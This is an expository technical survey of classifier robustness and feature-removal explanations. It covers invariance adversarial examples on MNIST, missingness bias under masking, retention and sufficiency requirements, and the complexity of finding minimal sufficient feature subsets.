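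The argument shows a limit of the specification but does not establish a limit on what a classifier can achieve. A perfect classifier would have neither failure and would be invariant at each x for every ε below ε*(x). The conflict arises because the specification uses a simple distance in place of the oracle.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, a programmer could build a perfect classifier by storing one labelled example of each class and giving any new input the label of the nearest example. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, the programmer could build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 for two inputs of the same class and to 1 for all other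 pairs.

Alignment is a very strict condition, since every 3, however slanted, must be closer to every other 3 than to any 8. The lemma therefore does not rule out a distance that fails this condition but still matches human judgement much better than ℓ2 or ℓ∞ does.

### Altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand sizeable changes.

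To alter an 8 by changing few pixels, their program takes all training images of other digits and makes many copies of each, slightly rotated, shifted, sheared or resized. It picks the copy closest to the 8, which might be a 3, and groups the pixels that differ substantially into clusters. Often only one cluster matters, such as the strokes that close the loops of the 8, so the program tries every combination of clusters and uses a generative model (a network trained to produce digits) to judge which results look most like a real digit. For ℓ∞ distance, it blends the original towards the chosen target as far as ε allows. The program doesn't use the classifiers under test, so the same images can be used to test all of them. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit.

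Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images used. The table gives the share of altered images for which at least 70% of labellers agreed on a new digit.

| Permitted change | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (ℓ0), 26 on average when successful | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
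| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An ε of 0.4 allows a black pixel (0) to rise to 0.4 and a white one (1) to fall to 0.6. Within this limit, the person using the editor succeeded in turning digits into others much more often than the program did, which suggests that the program's figures understate how many digits can be changed this way.

Classifiers built to resist attacks agreed with people less often than an ordinary classifier did on the images that people relabelled. The next table shows their accuracy under attack, which counts the original label as correct, and their agreement with people on the relabelled images. Binary-ABS is one of the classifiers built to resist attacks.

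| Classifier | Attack-tested, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Attack-tested, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Trained on attacks at ε = 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

These samples are small because people relabelled only a minority of the program's 100 images at each ε. The ordinary network also disagreed with people on two-thirds of the relabelled images at ε = 0.3, so robust training is not the only source of excessive invariance.

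The most telling case is a network that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 with a verified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the program's images for that ε, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time (Tramèr and colleagues give both 60% and 63%). On the hand-made images, its predictions agreed with people 12% of the time. A classifier that never changed its answer would score about the same, because people had relabelled 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it establishes that the prediction stays the same, and for many of these digits the prediction should have changed.

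### How a network can be too invariant and still accurate

A network can learn this much invariance only if no two training images with different labels are so close that the specification requires the same prediction for both. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the dataset lacks ambiguous images between two classes.

There must also be some cue that predicts the label and survives large changes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than one half. In MNIST this number is a fairly good sign of an 8 and withstands changes of 0.4, though it isn't what makes a digit an 8. They also construct artificial data in which one feature, equal to 0.5 or −0.5, determines the correct label, and another, equal to 1 or −1, agrees with it in almost all of the training data. A classifier that uses only the second feature keeps nearly all its accuracy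 under changes of up to 0.99. But a change of that size can always reverse the sign of the first feature, and therefore the correct label, so that the classifier is always wrong. Like other shortcuts, this one does not show up in test accuracy.

Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, describes how deep networks strongly tend to ignore features that don't help separate the training classes, and how training on attacked examples uses this tendency to make them robust. The same tendency could lead a network to ignore a feature that matters for the real task but isn't needed to separate the training classes.

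### Choosing the radius more carefully

Using a smaller ε reduces excessive invariance but does not eliminate it. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on attacks of different sizes and found that agreement with people fell as ε grew. But even networks trained with ε below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network. The invariance extended beyond the radius used in training. A network trained at ε = 0.2 was too invariant to changes of 0.3, although ordinary attacks of that size still reduced its accuracy to 6%. This is a problem with the training method, because a specification with ε = 0.1 probably requires no wrong answers on MNIST, but training a network to meet it can still produce some.

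A radius can also suit most inputs but be too large for some. On CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark allows each colour value to change by up to 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks, a record at the time. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled it, including a horse that no longer looked like one. From this small study they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, which limits people to a score of around 90%. A network could score higher only by giving some of these images labels that no longer fit. Formulas fitted to the training runs predict that networks will also level off near 90%.

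Current certificates for photographs mostly exclude changes that should alter the prediction, because they cover only very small distances. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, roughly four times the largest distance for which Hu and colleagues have published CIFAR-10 certificates for their Lipschitz networks.

Another reply is to let the permitted changes depend on the input. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) apply four separate changes to a photograph of a rose hip: noise, motion blur, a colour change and a change that turns it into another class. All four have the same ℓ∞ size, 240/255, so no ℓ∞ radius can separate the harmful one from the rest. Their measure, projected displacement, uses the directions from each input towards training images of other classes.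 It calculates how far a change moves the input in each direction, relative to the distance at which the label would change, and takes the largest result. Heavy blur can then count as a smaller change than a modest step towards another class.

Computing this measure exactly requires the oracle again, because it depends on where the correct label changes. The practical form estimates where the label changes from labelled training images, so it may miss directions that the training data don't represent. Another option is to use distances computed by neural networks trained on human judgements of similarity, but Muthukumar and colleagues point out that those networks are also vulnerable to attacks.

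Researchers can test the idea properly where they have a stand-in for the oracle. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that assign a class to each node of a network from its features and its links to other nodes. The usual specification allows an attacker to add or remove a few links. Gosch and colleagues generated artificial networks by known random rules, so they could calculate each node's most probable class before and after a change. In one setting, adding three links changed the most probable class for 47% of nodes. All the graph neural networks they tested kept some predictions the same even after the most probable class had changed, which they call over-robustness. For one common type of network, over-robustness accounted for 30% of the robustness that the usual test measured. Combining that network's predictions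 with the known labels of neighbouring nodes lowered the share to 21% without reducing test accuracy.

Gosch and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears when robustness is measured against the best possible classifier instead of a fixed number of links. The most accurate classifier for a newly added node then has neither failure, which supports the view that the fixed limit causes the tradeoff. Nobody can calculate the best possible classifier for real networks, so their evidence there was only indirect. In a standard real-world dataset, the typical prediction for a node with a single link stayed the same after more than ten changes to its links.

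### Training against both failures

Augmentation, or adding transformed copies of the training data, can weaken misleading cues. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that they slightly rotated and shifted, then attacked. These networks' predictions matched people's labels more often than those of networks trained on digits that were only attacked, but at large ε they still did worse than an undefended network.

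In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers directly on invariance adversarial examples. They used Tramèr and colleagues' program to alter 500 digits, had ten people label them, and added them to the training data. They then tested the classifiers against ordinary attacks at ε = 0.3 and on the 100 hand-made invariance examples that Tramèr and colleagues had published.

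| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity attacks | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| On sensitivity attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On sensitivity attacks, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| On both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both attacks together gave the best compromise over a wide range of mixtures of the two, but it did not beat either specialist network on the attack that network was trained for. Results also fluctuated during training, and at one point the network reached 87% and 76%. Accuracy depended heavily on how the labels were assigned. When Rauter and colleagues used labels assigned by the program instead of by people, an ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

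Invariance examples are easier to produce in bulk for text, because a program can replace a word with its opposite. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) did this for natural language inference and for deciding whether two questions are duplicates. In one pair, both questions asked for the difference between analog and digital systems. After "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them, the classifier still labeled them duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

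Their own training method penalises the network if its internal representation of a sentence is far from that of a version with synonyms, or close to that of a version with an antonym. The table gives results for RoBERTa, a widely used language model, on natural language inference. SAFER trains on random synonym replacements, and A2T trains on attacked examples.

| Training | Accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
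|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER shows the same tradeoff as the digits, and the balanced method adds protection against antonyms but loses most of the protection against synonyms. The tradeoff is not universal, though. A2T reduced successful synonym attacks by a third and hardly affected antonym attacks. On the duplicate-question task, it made another model, BERT, more resistant to both. Inserting or removing "not" produced a clear tradeoff for duplicate questions but none for inference. The antonym figures are approximate because swapping in an antonym does not always change the correct label. For example, replacing "great" with "bad" in the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" does not affect a conclusion drawn from the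 second half.

### Larger images

For full-resolution photographs, there is less evidence, and some of it points the other way. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a method that searches for images that differ as much as possible from a starting image but still produce the same response in a network. People then classified these images. Their performance correlated strongly with that of other networks on the images made from every robustly trained network, but on only some of the images made from standard networks. Robust training therefore seems to bring a network's invariances closer to human perception, though one robust network's invariances remained specific to it.

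This does not contradict the digit experiments, which concern the final prediction within a limited distance of an input, in directions chosen because they lead to another class. A network can have sensible invariances overall and still keep the same prediction after a short step in such a direction. Tramèr and colleagues expect the tradeoff to appear on photographs once networks become robust to large enough changes. They cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

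*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies very large changes to an input that leave the prediction unchanged. Earlier work of this type had already included experiments on ImageNet, where images made to fool one network fooled others much less often than ordinary adversarial examples do. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether robustness to small changes makes a network better or worse at detecting such large ones.

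## Removing part of an input, and what may be required of the prediction

An edit within a small radius changes feature values without removing any features. Most classifiers have no defined way to handle an input with features missing. For example, the toy classifier computes 2a + b + c − 1.5, which has no value without a. Anyone who tests a classifier on partial inputs must therefore first decide how to fill in the missing features.

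Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, give a condition that any such decision should meet. Let S be the set of features that stay, x_S their values, and F(x, S) the classifier's output after the removal of everything else. Then

F(x, S) = F(x′, S) whenever x_S = x′_S.

After removal, two inputs that agree on the remaining features must get the same output. Blurring part of a photograph does not meet this condition, because large shapes such as mountains survive the blur and can still affect the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, nevertheless recommends blurring as one of the better ways to erase image content, while noting that the field has not agreed on a best method. Blurring may be good enough for a rough picture of what a network relies on, but it is a poor basis for a specification about missing content.

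### Five removal operations

- Deleting tokens (words or pieces of words) works for text, because text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths. Deletion also moves all later words forward. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, removes passages from the material given to a language model, and warns that part of the measured effect may come from the shorter text and the shifted positions.
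- A mask symbol marks the place of a missing word, so the other words keep their positions. Many language models learn such a symbol during their initial training.
- A fixed filler r, such as black, grey or the average pixel value, gives F(x_S) = f(x_S, r), where r supplies the values of the missing features.
- Averaging over plausible completions gives F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the classifier's mean output over inputs that share the remaining features, weighted by how often they occur. Covert and colleagues argue that only this operation agrees with the rules of probability. It is hard to compute, so practical versions use simpler distributions or a few samples from a generative model.
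- Allowing every completion produces a set of outputs instead of one, and the specification must hold for all of them.

The choice can decide the verdict. Suppose that only b = 1 remains of the toy input (1,1,1), which the classifier labelled positive.

| Values given to a and c | Score | Still positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | −0.5 | No |
| Both 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Average of the four combinations, equally weighted | 1.0 | Yes |
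| Every combination | −0.5 to 2.5 | Not always |

The average also depends on the weights. If a and c were both 0 in 80% of the inputs with b = 1, and the other three combinations were equally common, the average score would be −0.1 and the prediction would change.

With text, the removal operation can even change the correct label. Deleting "not" from "The film is not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing "not" with a mask symbol gives "The film is (blank) good", where the blank could stand for "very" or "not".

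Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the choice of filler affects LIME, a popular method that scores regions of an image by replacing them with filler and observing how the prediction changes. They ran LIME on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with eight different filler colours. The regions LIME ranked highest with one colour agreed with those it ranked highest with another hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

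### Measuring the mask instead of the missing content

A photograph with black squares over it is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the loss of content or the strange appearance of the squares.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used retraining to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar images. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained the same type of network from scratch on photographs altered the same way, and it reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information for at least that accuracy. Lost information explains at most 13 of the 76 points by which the original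 network's accuracy fell, and the rest comes from the network's unfamiliarity with such images.

The errors also reflect the shape of the mask. Jain and colleagues blacked out random squares of 16 by 16 pixels and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". For example, it classified a photograph of a flatworm with black squares scattered over it as a crossword puzzle. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the original class. Predictions changed quickly as squares were removed, even when the researchers removed the least relevant ones first.

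The effect could be harmful in medicine. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words from a text classifier's input. They removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the words by each method and measured accuracy on sentence pairs for natural language inference and on film-review sentences. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the words with the mask symbol or made the network's attention operation ignore them. Cutting the words out was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention method,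 and replacing their vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol. Averaging over completions written by another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Hase and colleagues object instead that the model never learned in training what a mask means. They reject the usual form of the objection because, for a particular trained model, replacing the features is clearly what changed the prediction. If a classifier is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary, for example, masking the word leaves only the mask symbol. That symbol never occurred in training for this task, so the prediction depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting values. An explanation based on that prediction therefore reveals little about what the classifier learned from data.

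This problem is serious for explanations but less so for some specifications. If a camera will photograph signs with black tape on them, a network that classifies the tape as a crossword has failed, whatever the cause. The objection matters when the mask only represents missing input and will never appear in use.

A removal specification also leaves room for cheating. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a detector for incomplete texts to a text classifier. Their system returned the classifier's normal output on complete texts and whatever confidence would score best on partial ones. For film reviews, this raised one standard score, the drop in confidence after supposedly important words are removed, from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing any prediction on a complete review. A classifier could satisfy a removal specification in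 the same way, for example by lowering its confidence whenever it detects a mask.

### Replies to the objection

The most direct remedy is to train on masked inputs. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with only 5% to 50% of its words. Accuracy on partial texts rose by up to 22.9 points, accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Jain and colleagues removed half of the square patches from images during training, which eliminated most of ResNet-50's sensitivity to black squares.

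These partial copies keep the label of the complete text, even where the words that justified it are gone. Even so, as Covert and colleagues note, a model that minimises the usual loss function will approximate p(Y | x_S), the probability of each label given what remains. For a completely masked text, that is the frequency of each class. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that models with ordinary training did worse on completely masked texts than a rule that always picks the most common class, and that training with masks removed this deficit.

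Retraining also has limits. Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network differs from the one under examination. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, removing exactly the pixels that show a bird leaves a hole with the bird's outline. Removing pixels at random gives no such cue.

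Some architectures do not need a filler. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and processes them as a set of tokens, each with a record of its position, so a program can leave some out. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a small vision transformer usually kept its prediction when large parts of the image were dropped, and otherwise tended to choose a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and describes dropping patches as free of this bias. That claim does not extend to all built-in support for missing data, because Sridhar and colleagues found that the support in XGBoost, a program that builds classifiers from decision trees, sometimes made the bias worse. Their tumour example also comes from a vision transformer, but they blacked the patches out instead of dropping them.

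Learned completions make partial inputs look natural again. With perfect completions and a classifier that gave perfect probabilities, averaging the classifier's predictions over the completions would give the best possible guess from the remaining words. Averaging did poorly in Hase and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that the completions or the classifier fell well short of that. Good completions cause a different problem, because a generative model given half of a stop sign will probably fill in the other half, and the classifier then receives a whole sign.

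Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its scores. If z is the list of class scores for a masked input, the corrected scores are Wz + b, with W and b fitted so that the prediction matches the one for the complete input. For two classes this takes six numbers, and it often reduced the bias more than retraining did. They measure bias as

KL(class shares on masked inputs ‖ class shares on complete inputs),

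where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The measure looks only at totals. A sensible classifier that fell back on the most common class whenever it could see nothing useful would score badly on it.

### Retention, sufficiency and non-increase

Once we have chosen how to remove part of the input, we can require three different things of the prediction. Let c be the class that the classifier predicts for the complete input x, and let f_c(x) be the probability it assigns to c.

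1. Retention: the predicted class for F(x_S) is c, for every removal in a stated list.
2. Sufficiency of a named subset S: the predicted class for f(x_S, z) is c, for every completion z.
3. Non-increase: F_c(x_S) ≤ f_c(x), for every removal in a stated list.

A part of an input that keeps the prediction under one fixed filler is easy to mistake for a sufficient one. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) kept the quarter of a goldfish photograph that an explanation method rated most important and blacked out the rest. The classifier still predicted "goldfish", but the prediction changed to "axolotl" when they restored one more patch of the original photograph. The first quarter was filler-sufficient, meaning that it kept the prediction with this one filler, but it did not guarantee the prediction when the rest of the image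 had other contents.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) distinguish this fixed-filler version from two others. One requires the prediction to hold for every completion within a given distance of the original values, and the other requires it to hold with at least a given probability when the completion is random. They also warn that mixing the kept values with new ones can produce unnatural inputs, which can lead to a wrong judgment about sufficiency. Allowing every completion removes the need to choose a filler, but the judgment then depends on many inputs that would never occur.

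Retention prevents a removal from lowering the classifier's confidence so far that its prediction changes, while non-increase prevents a removal from raising that confidence. A classifier can meet either requirement without the other, as the toy classifier shows with 0 as the filler. At (1,1,1), no removal can raise the score, so non-increase holds, but removing a and b together makes the prediction negative and violates retention. At (0,1,0), the score is −0.5 and the prediction is negative. Removing b lowers the score to −1.5, so retention holds, but the classifier becomes more confident in its prediction, which violates non-increase.

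### When a prediction should survive

Retention is the right requirement exactly when the remaining features still determine the label that the labelling oracle gives. Suppose that two inputs agree on the remaining features but have different correct labels. Under Covert and colleagues' condition, the classifier must give both the same answer after removal. To satisfy retention on both, it must also have given the two complete inputs that same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

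"Determines" has to refer only to inputs that can really occur, because almost any remainder could be completed in some bizarre way that changes the label. The table below shows how the requirements apply to four cases under this reading, and its fourth column is about a classifier that labels complete inputs correctly.

| Removed content | Correct label for the remainder | Retention | Is the remainder sufficient? | Non-increase |
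|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a stop sign | Stop sign | Right | Yes | Right but weak |
| The premise of an entailment pair | None, or neutral | Wrong | No | Right but weak |
| "not", deleted from "The film is not good" | Positive instead of negative | Wrong | No | Right but weak |
| The scan that a medical question asks about | None | Wrong | No | Right but weak |

Non-increase alone is too weak to be safe for the stop sign. It would allow a classifier to stop recognising the sign as soon as a branch covered part of it, so this case also needs retention.

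In the entailment pair, the hypothesis "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy" could be paired with a premise that supports it or one that contradicts it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled collections for testing explanations, and in one of them annotators highlighted the words that support each pair's label. For entailment pairs, they had to highlight at least one word of the premise. Without a premise, "entailment" is the wrong label. One could argue that "neutral" is the correct one, because an empty premise neither entails nor contradicts anything. Non-increase would still let the classifier keep its 86.4% confidence in entailment.

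Some tasks have a label for missing evidence. FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check against source texts, has the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Deleting the relevant passage makes the third label correct, so a classifier that still answers "supported" has made an ordinary error. DeYoung and colleagues' version of FEVER omits the third label, so a classifier trained on it must choose "supported" or "refuted" even when the passage is missing.

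In the missing-scan example, checking sufficiency can reveal that a classifier ignores the scan. Two patients with different scans can prompt the same question, so the question text alone will not be sufficient for a classifier that reads scans properly. If a verifier proves that the text is sufficient, the scan has no influence on that prediction.

Non-increase gives the right result in all four cases, but it is safe only where the removed content did not count against the prediction. Deleting "not" from "The food was good but not great" makes a mildly positive sentence more positive, so a correct classifier may become more confident. Removing a feature by averaging over its values can also raise confidence. At the toy input (0,1,1), the score is 0.5 and the prediction is positive. If a is removed and its two values are equally likely, the average score is 1.5, because a = 0 was evidence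 against the positive class.

### Other meanings of "sufficiency"

In natural language processing, "sufficiency" often refers to a score. DeYoung and colleagues define it as the model's probability for its prediction on the full text minus its probability for the same class on the highlighted words alone. Lower is better, though Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign. A good score does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same under other completions, or even on the highlighted words alone. With two classes, a fall from 52% to 47% changes the prediction but gives a good score of 0.05, while a fall from 99% to 60% leaves the prediction unchanged but gives a poor score of 0.39. Hsia and colleagues inflated the companion score, comprehensiveness. This score is negative when removing the highlighted words makes the model more confident, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive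 if those words were the reason for the prediction.

In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. For repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. The definition does not involve a classifier or its predictions.

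In fairness research, sufficiency means that among people who receive the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group. A lender's credit score meets this condition if applicants with the same score, say 700, repay at the same rate in every group.

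## Parts of an input that guarantee the prediction

A set S of features is sufficient for the prediction on an input x if every allowed input that agrees with x on S gets the same prediction:

f(x′) = f(x) for every allowed x′ with x′_S = x_S.

Here f gives the predicted class. The features in S keep their values from x, and the others are free. "Allowed" may cover every combination of values of the free features, or only the combinations within some distance of x. Researchers also call S a sufficient reason, or an abductive explanation, because it explains why the classifier made this prediction.

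The set of all features is always sufficient but doesn't explain the prediction, so researchers look for small sufficient subsets. A sufficient subset is minimal if dropping any one feature removes the guarantee, and minimum if no other sufficient subset has fewer features. Every minimum subset is minimal, but a minimal subset can be much larger than the minimum.

The toy classifier's score is 2a + b + c − 1.5. Starting from (1,1,1), setting all the free features to 0 lowers the score the most. The table gives the score in that worst case.

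| Fixed at 1 | Lowest possible score | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | No | – |
| a | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| b | −0.5 | No | – |
| c | −0.5 | No | – |
| a and b | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| a and c | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| b and c | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| a, b and c | 2.5 | Yes | No |

The minimal sufficient subsets are {a} and {b, c}, and only {a} is also minimum.

The result depends on which inputs are allowed. If b could be 1 only in inputs where a is also 1, then b alone would guarantee a score of at least 1.5 and would be sufficient. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) mentions a proposal to infer such rules first and then look for subsets that are sufficient under them. The proposal responds to the criticism that worst-case sufficiency considers inputs that never occur.

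### What would have to change

A related definition is that a set Y of features is contrastive if changing only features in Y can change the prediction. Such a set explains why the classifier did not choose another class. In the toy classifier at (1,1,1), the minimal contrastive sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. Flipping both features in either set lowers the score to −0.5, while flipping any single feature, or b and c together, does not change the prediction.

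The contrastive sets determine the sufficient subsets, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The contrastive sets {a, b} and {a, c} have exactly two minimal hitting sets, {a} and {b, c}, which are the minimal sufficient subsets. Conversely, a set that hits both {a} and {b, c} must contain a and at least one of b and c, so the minimal hitting sets are the contrastive sets {a, b} and {a, c}.

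This duality holds for every classifier, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) traces it to earlier work on fault diagnosis. If S contains no feature from some contrastive set, changing the features in that set can change the prediction while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some allowed input that agrees with x on S gets a different prediction, and the features in which it differs from x form a contrastive set that shares no feature with S.

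Duality can show that no small sufficient subset exists. If a program finds ten contrastive sets, no two of which share a feature, every sufficient subset has at least ten features. The size of the smallest contrastive set also determines an input's Hamming radius. At (1,1,1) the smallest contrastive sets have two features, so the toy classifier is invariant there to one flip but not to two.

By the same duality, a feature that is in no minimal sufficient subset is in no minimal contrastive set either, so it is strictly irrelevant to the prediction. Popular importance scores can get this wrong. Marques-Silva gives the example of a small decision tree that computes a number from three features. For one input, the first feature alone guarantees the output of ½, and the other two are irrelevant. SHAP, a widely used method that averages each feature's effect over different settings of the others,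 gives the first feature a score of exactly 0 and the irrelevant features scores of −0.06 and −0.25.

### Restricting the distance

Sufficiency is very strict if the free features can take any value. Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier with three real-valued features that predicts class 1 if x1 lies between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3. At the input (1,1,1), the only sufficient subset contains all three features, because x2 or x3 alone can grow large enough to violate the second condition.

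They therefore define distance-restricted sufficiency, which considers only inputs x′ within ε of x. If the changes to the three features can total at most 1, fixing x1 is enough to guarantee the prediction, because x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3 while 4·x1 stays at 4.

A subset S of the features of an input x is sufficient if the prediction is locally invariant around x when the features in S are held fixed. The perturbation set is the usual region around x, restricted to the inputs that agree with x on S. A verifier that works with ranges of values can therefore check whether S is sufficient by giving each feature in S a range of zero width.

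A classifier is invariant within ε of x exactly when the empty set is sufficient at that distance. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) point out in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* that the empty set is then the only minimal sufficient subset and no contrastive sets exist. When the classifier is not invariant, holding the features in a minimal sufficient subset fixed guarantees the prediction within ε. Increasing ε only adds inputs that could change the prediction, so the size of the smallest sufficient subset can grow with ε but never shrink.

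### Finding a minimal subset

The standard method, called the deletion algorithm, needs only a tool that can check robustness while some features stay fixed.

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature, in addition to any that are already free, and ask the tool whether an allowed input now changes the prediction.
3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
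4. Repeat until each feature has had one turn.

In the toy classifier, if the algorithm tries to free a, b and c in that order, it returns {b, c}. Freeing a is safe because the score stays at 0.5 or above. Freeing b as well would allow a score of −0.5, so b stays fixed, and c stays fixed for the same reason. The order c, b, a gives {a}, because freeing c and then b is safe but freeing a as well would allow a score of −1.5. The algorithm always finds a minimal subset, but the order determines which one, and it may not be the smallest.

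One pass over the features is enough, because if freeing a feature allowed a counterexample early on, it would still allow one later, when more features are free.

If the checking tool runs out of time or cannot find a proof, Huang and Marques-Silva assume a counterexample exists and keep the feature fixed. The final subset is then still sufficient, though it may not be minimal. But the tool must not miss a real counterexample, because the algorithm would then free a feature that matters. An attack can miss one, so it cannot safely replace a verifier.

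Huang and Marques-Silva tested the method on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. These networks have only five input features, so finding each subset took five checks. Earlier exact methods, which let the free features take any value, could handle only about 20 units.

An image has hundreds or thousands of features, and whether one can safely be freed depends on which others are free. In the toy classifier, freeing any single feature is safe, but freeing all three is not. Boumazouza and colleagues explain in their paper on FAME that features may be irrelevant one at a time and still decide the prediction jointly, so separate checks cannot justify freeing several together. However, if freeing one more feature allows a counterexample, that feature must stay fixed no matter which others are freed later, so a program can test many features in parallel and fix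 all those that fail.

### How hard the problem is

For some types of classifier, a program can find a minimal sufficient subset in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Marques-Silva lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers (which combine the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent) and monotone classifiers. In a monotone classifier, raising a feature can push the prediction in only one direction, so checking whether a subset is sufficient takes a single run with every feature outside the subset at its worst value. The table for the toy classifier was computed this way.

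To check whether a set of features is sufficient for a decision tree's prediction, a program holds those features fixed and looks for a path to a different output that changing the other features could reach. The features tested along the input's own path are sufficient, but some are often redundant, and the number of redundant features can be arbitrarily large. This weakens the common claim that a decision tree is its own explanation.

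The problem is intractable in the worst case for decision lists, random forests and other ensembles of trees, but in practice, programs that solve large logic problems can often handle these classifiers.

For a ReLU network, checking even one subset means deciding whether a counterexample exists, which is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The deletion algorithm has to run this check once for each feature.

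Finding a minimum subset is harder still. The problem is to decide whether a small subset exists such that every completion keeps the prediction. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues prove that this is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks, so it is widely believed to be harder than any problem in NP. A program would have to search through the subsets and, for each one, rule out a counterexample among all completions. With a fixed filler, checking each subset takes a single run of the network, and the problem is only NP-complete.

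The problem is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard if we accept a subset within a factor n^(½−δ) of the minimum size, where n is the number of features and δ is any number above zero. For scale, √n is 28 for an image of 784 pixels. These theorems concern the worst case, and Bassan and colleagues note that they do not directly limit how fast a heuristic method runs in practice.

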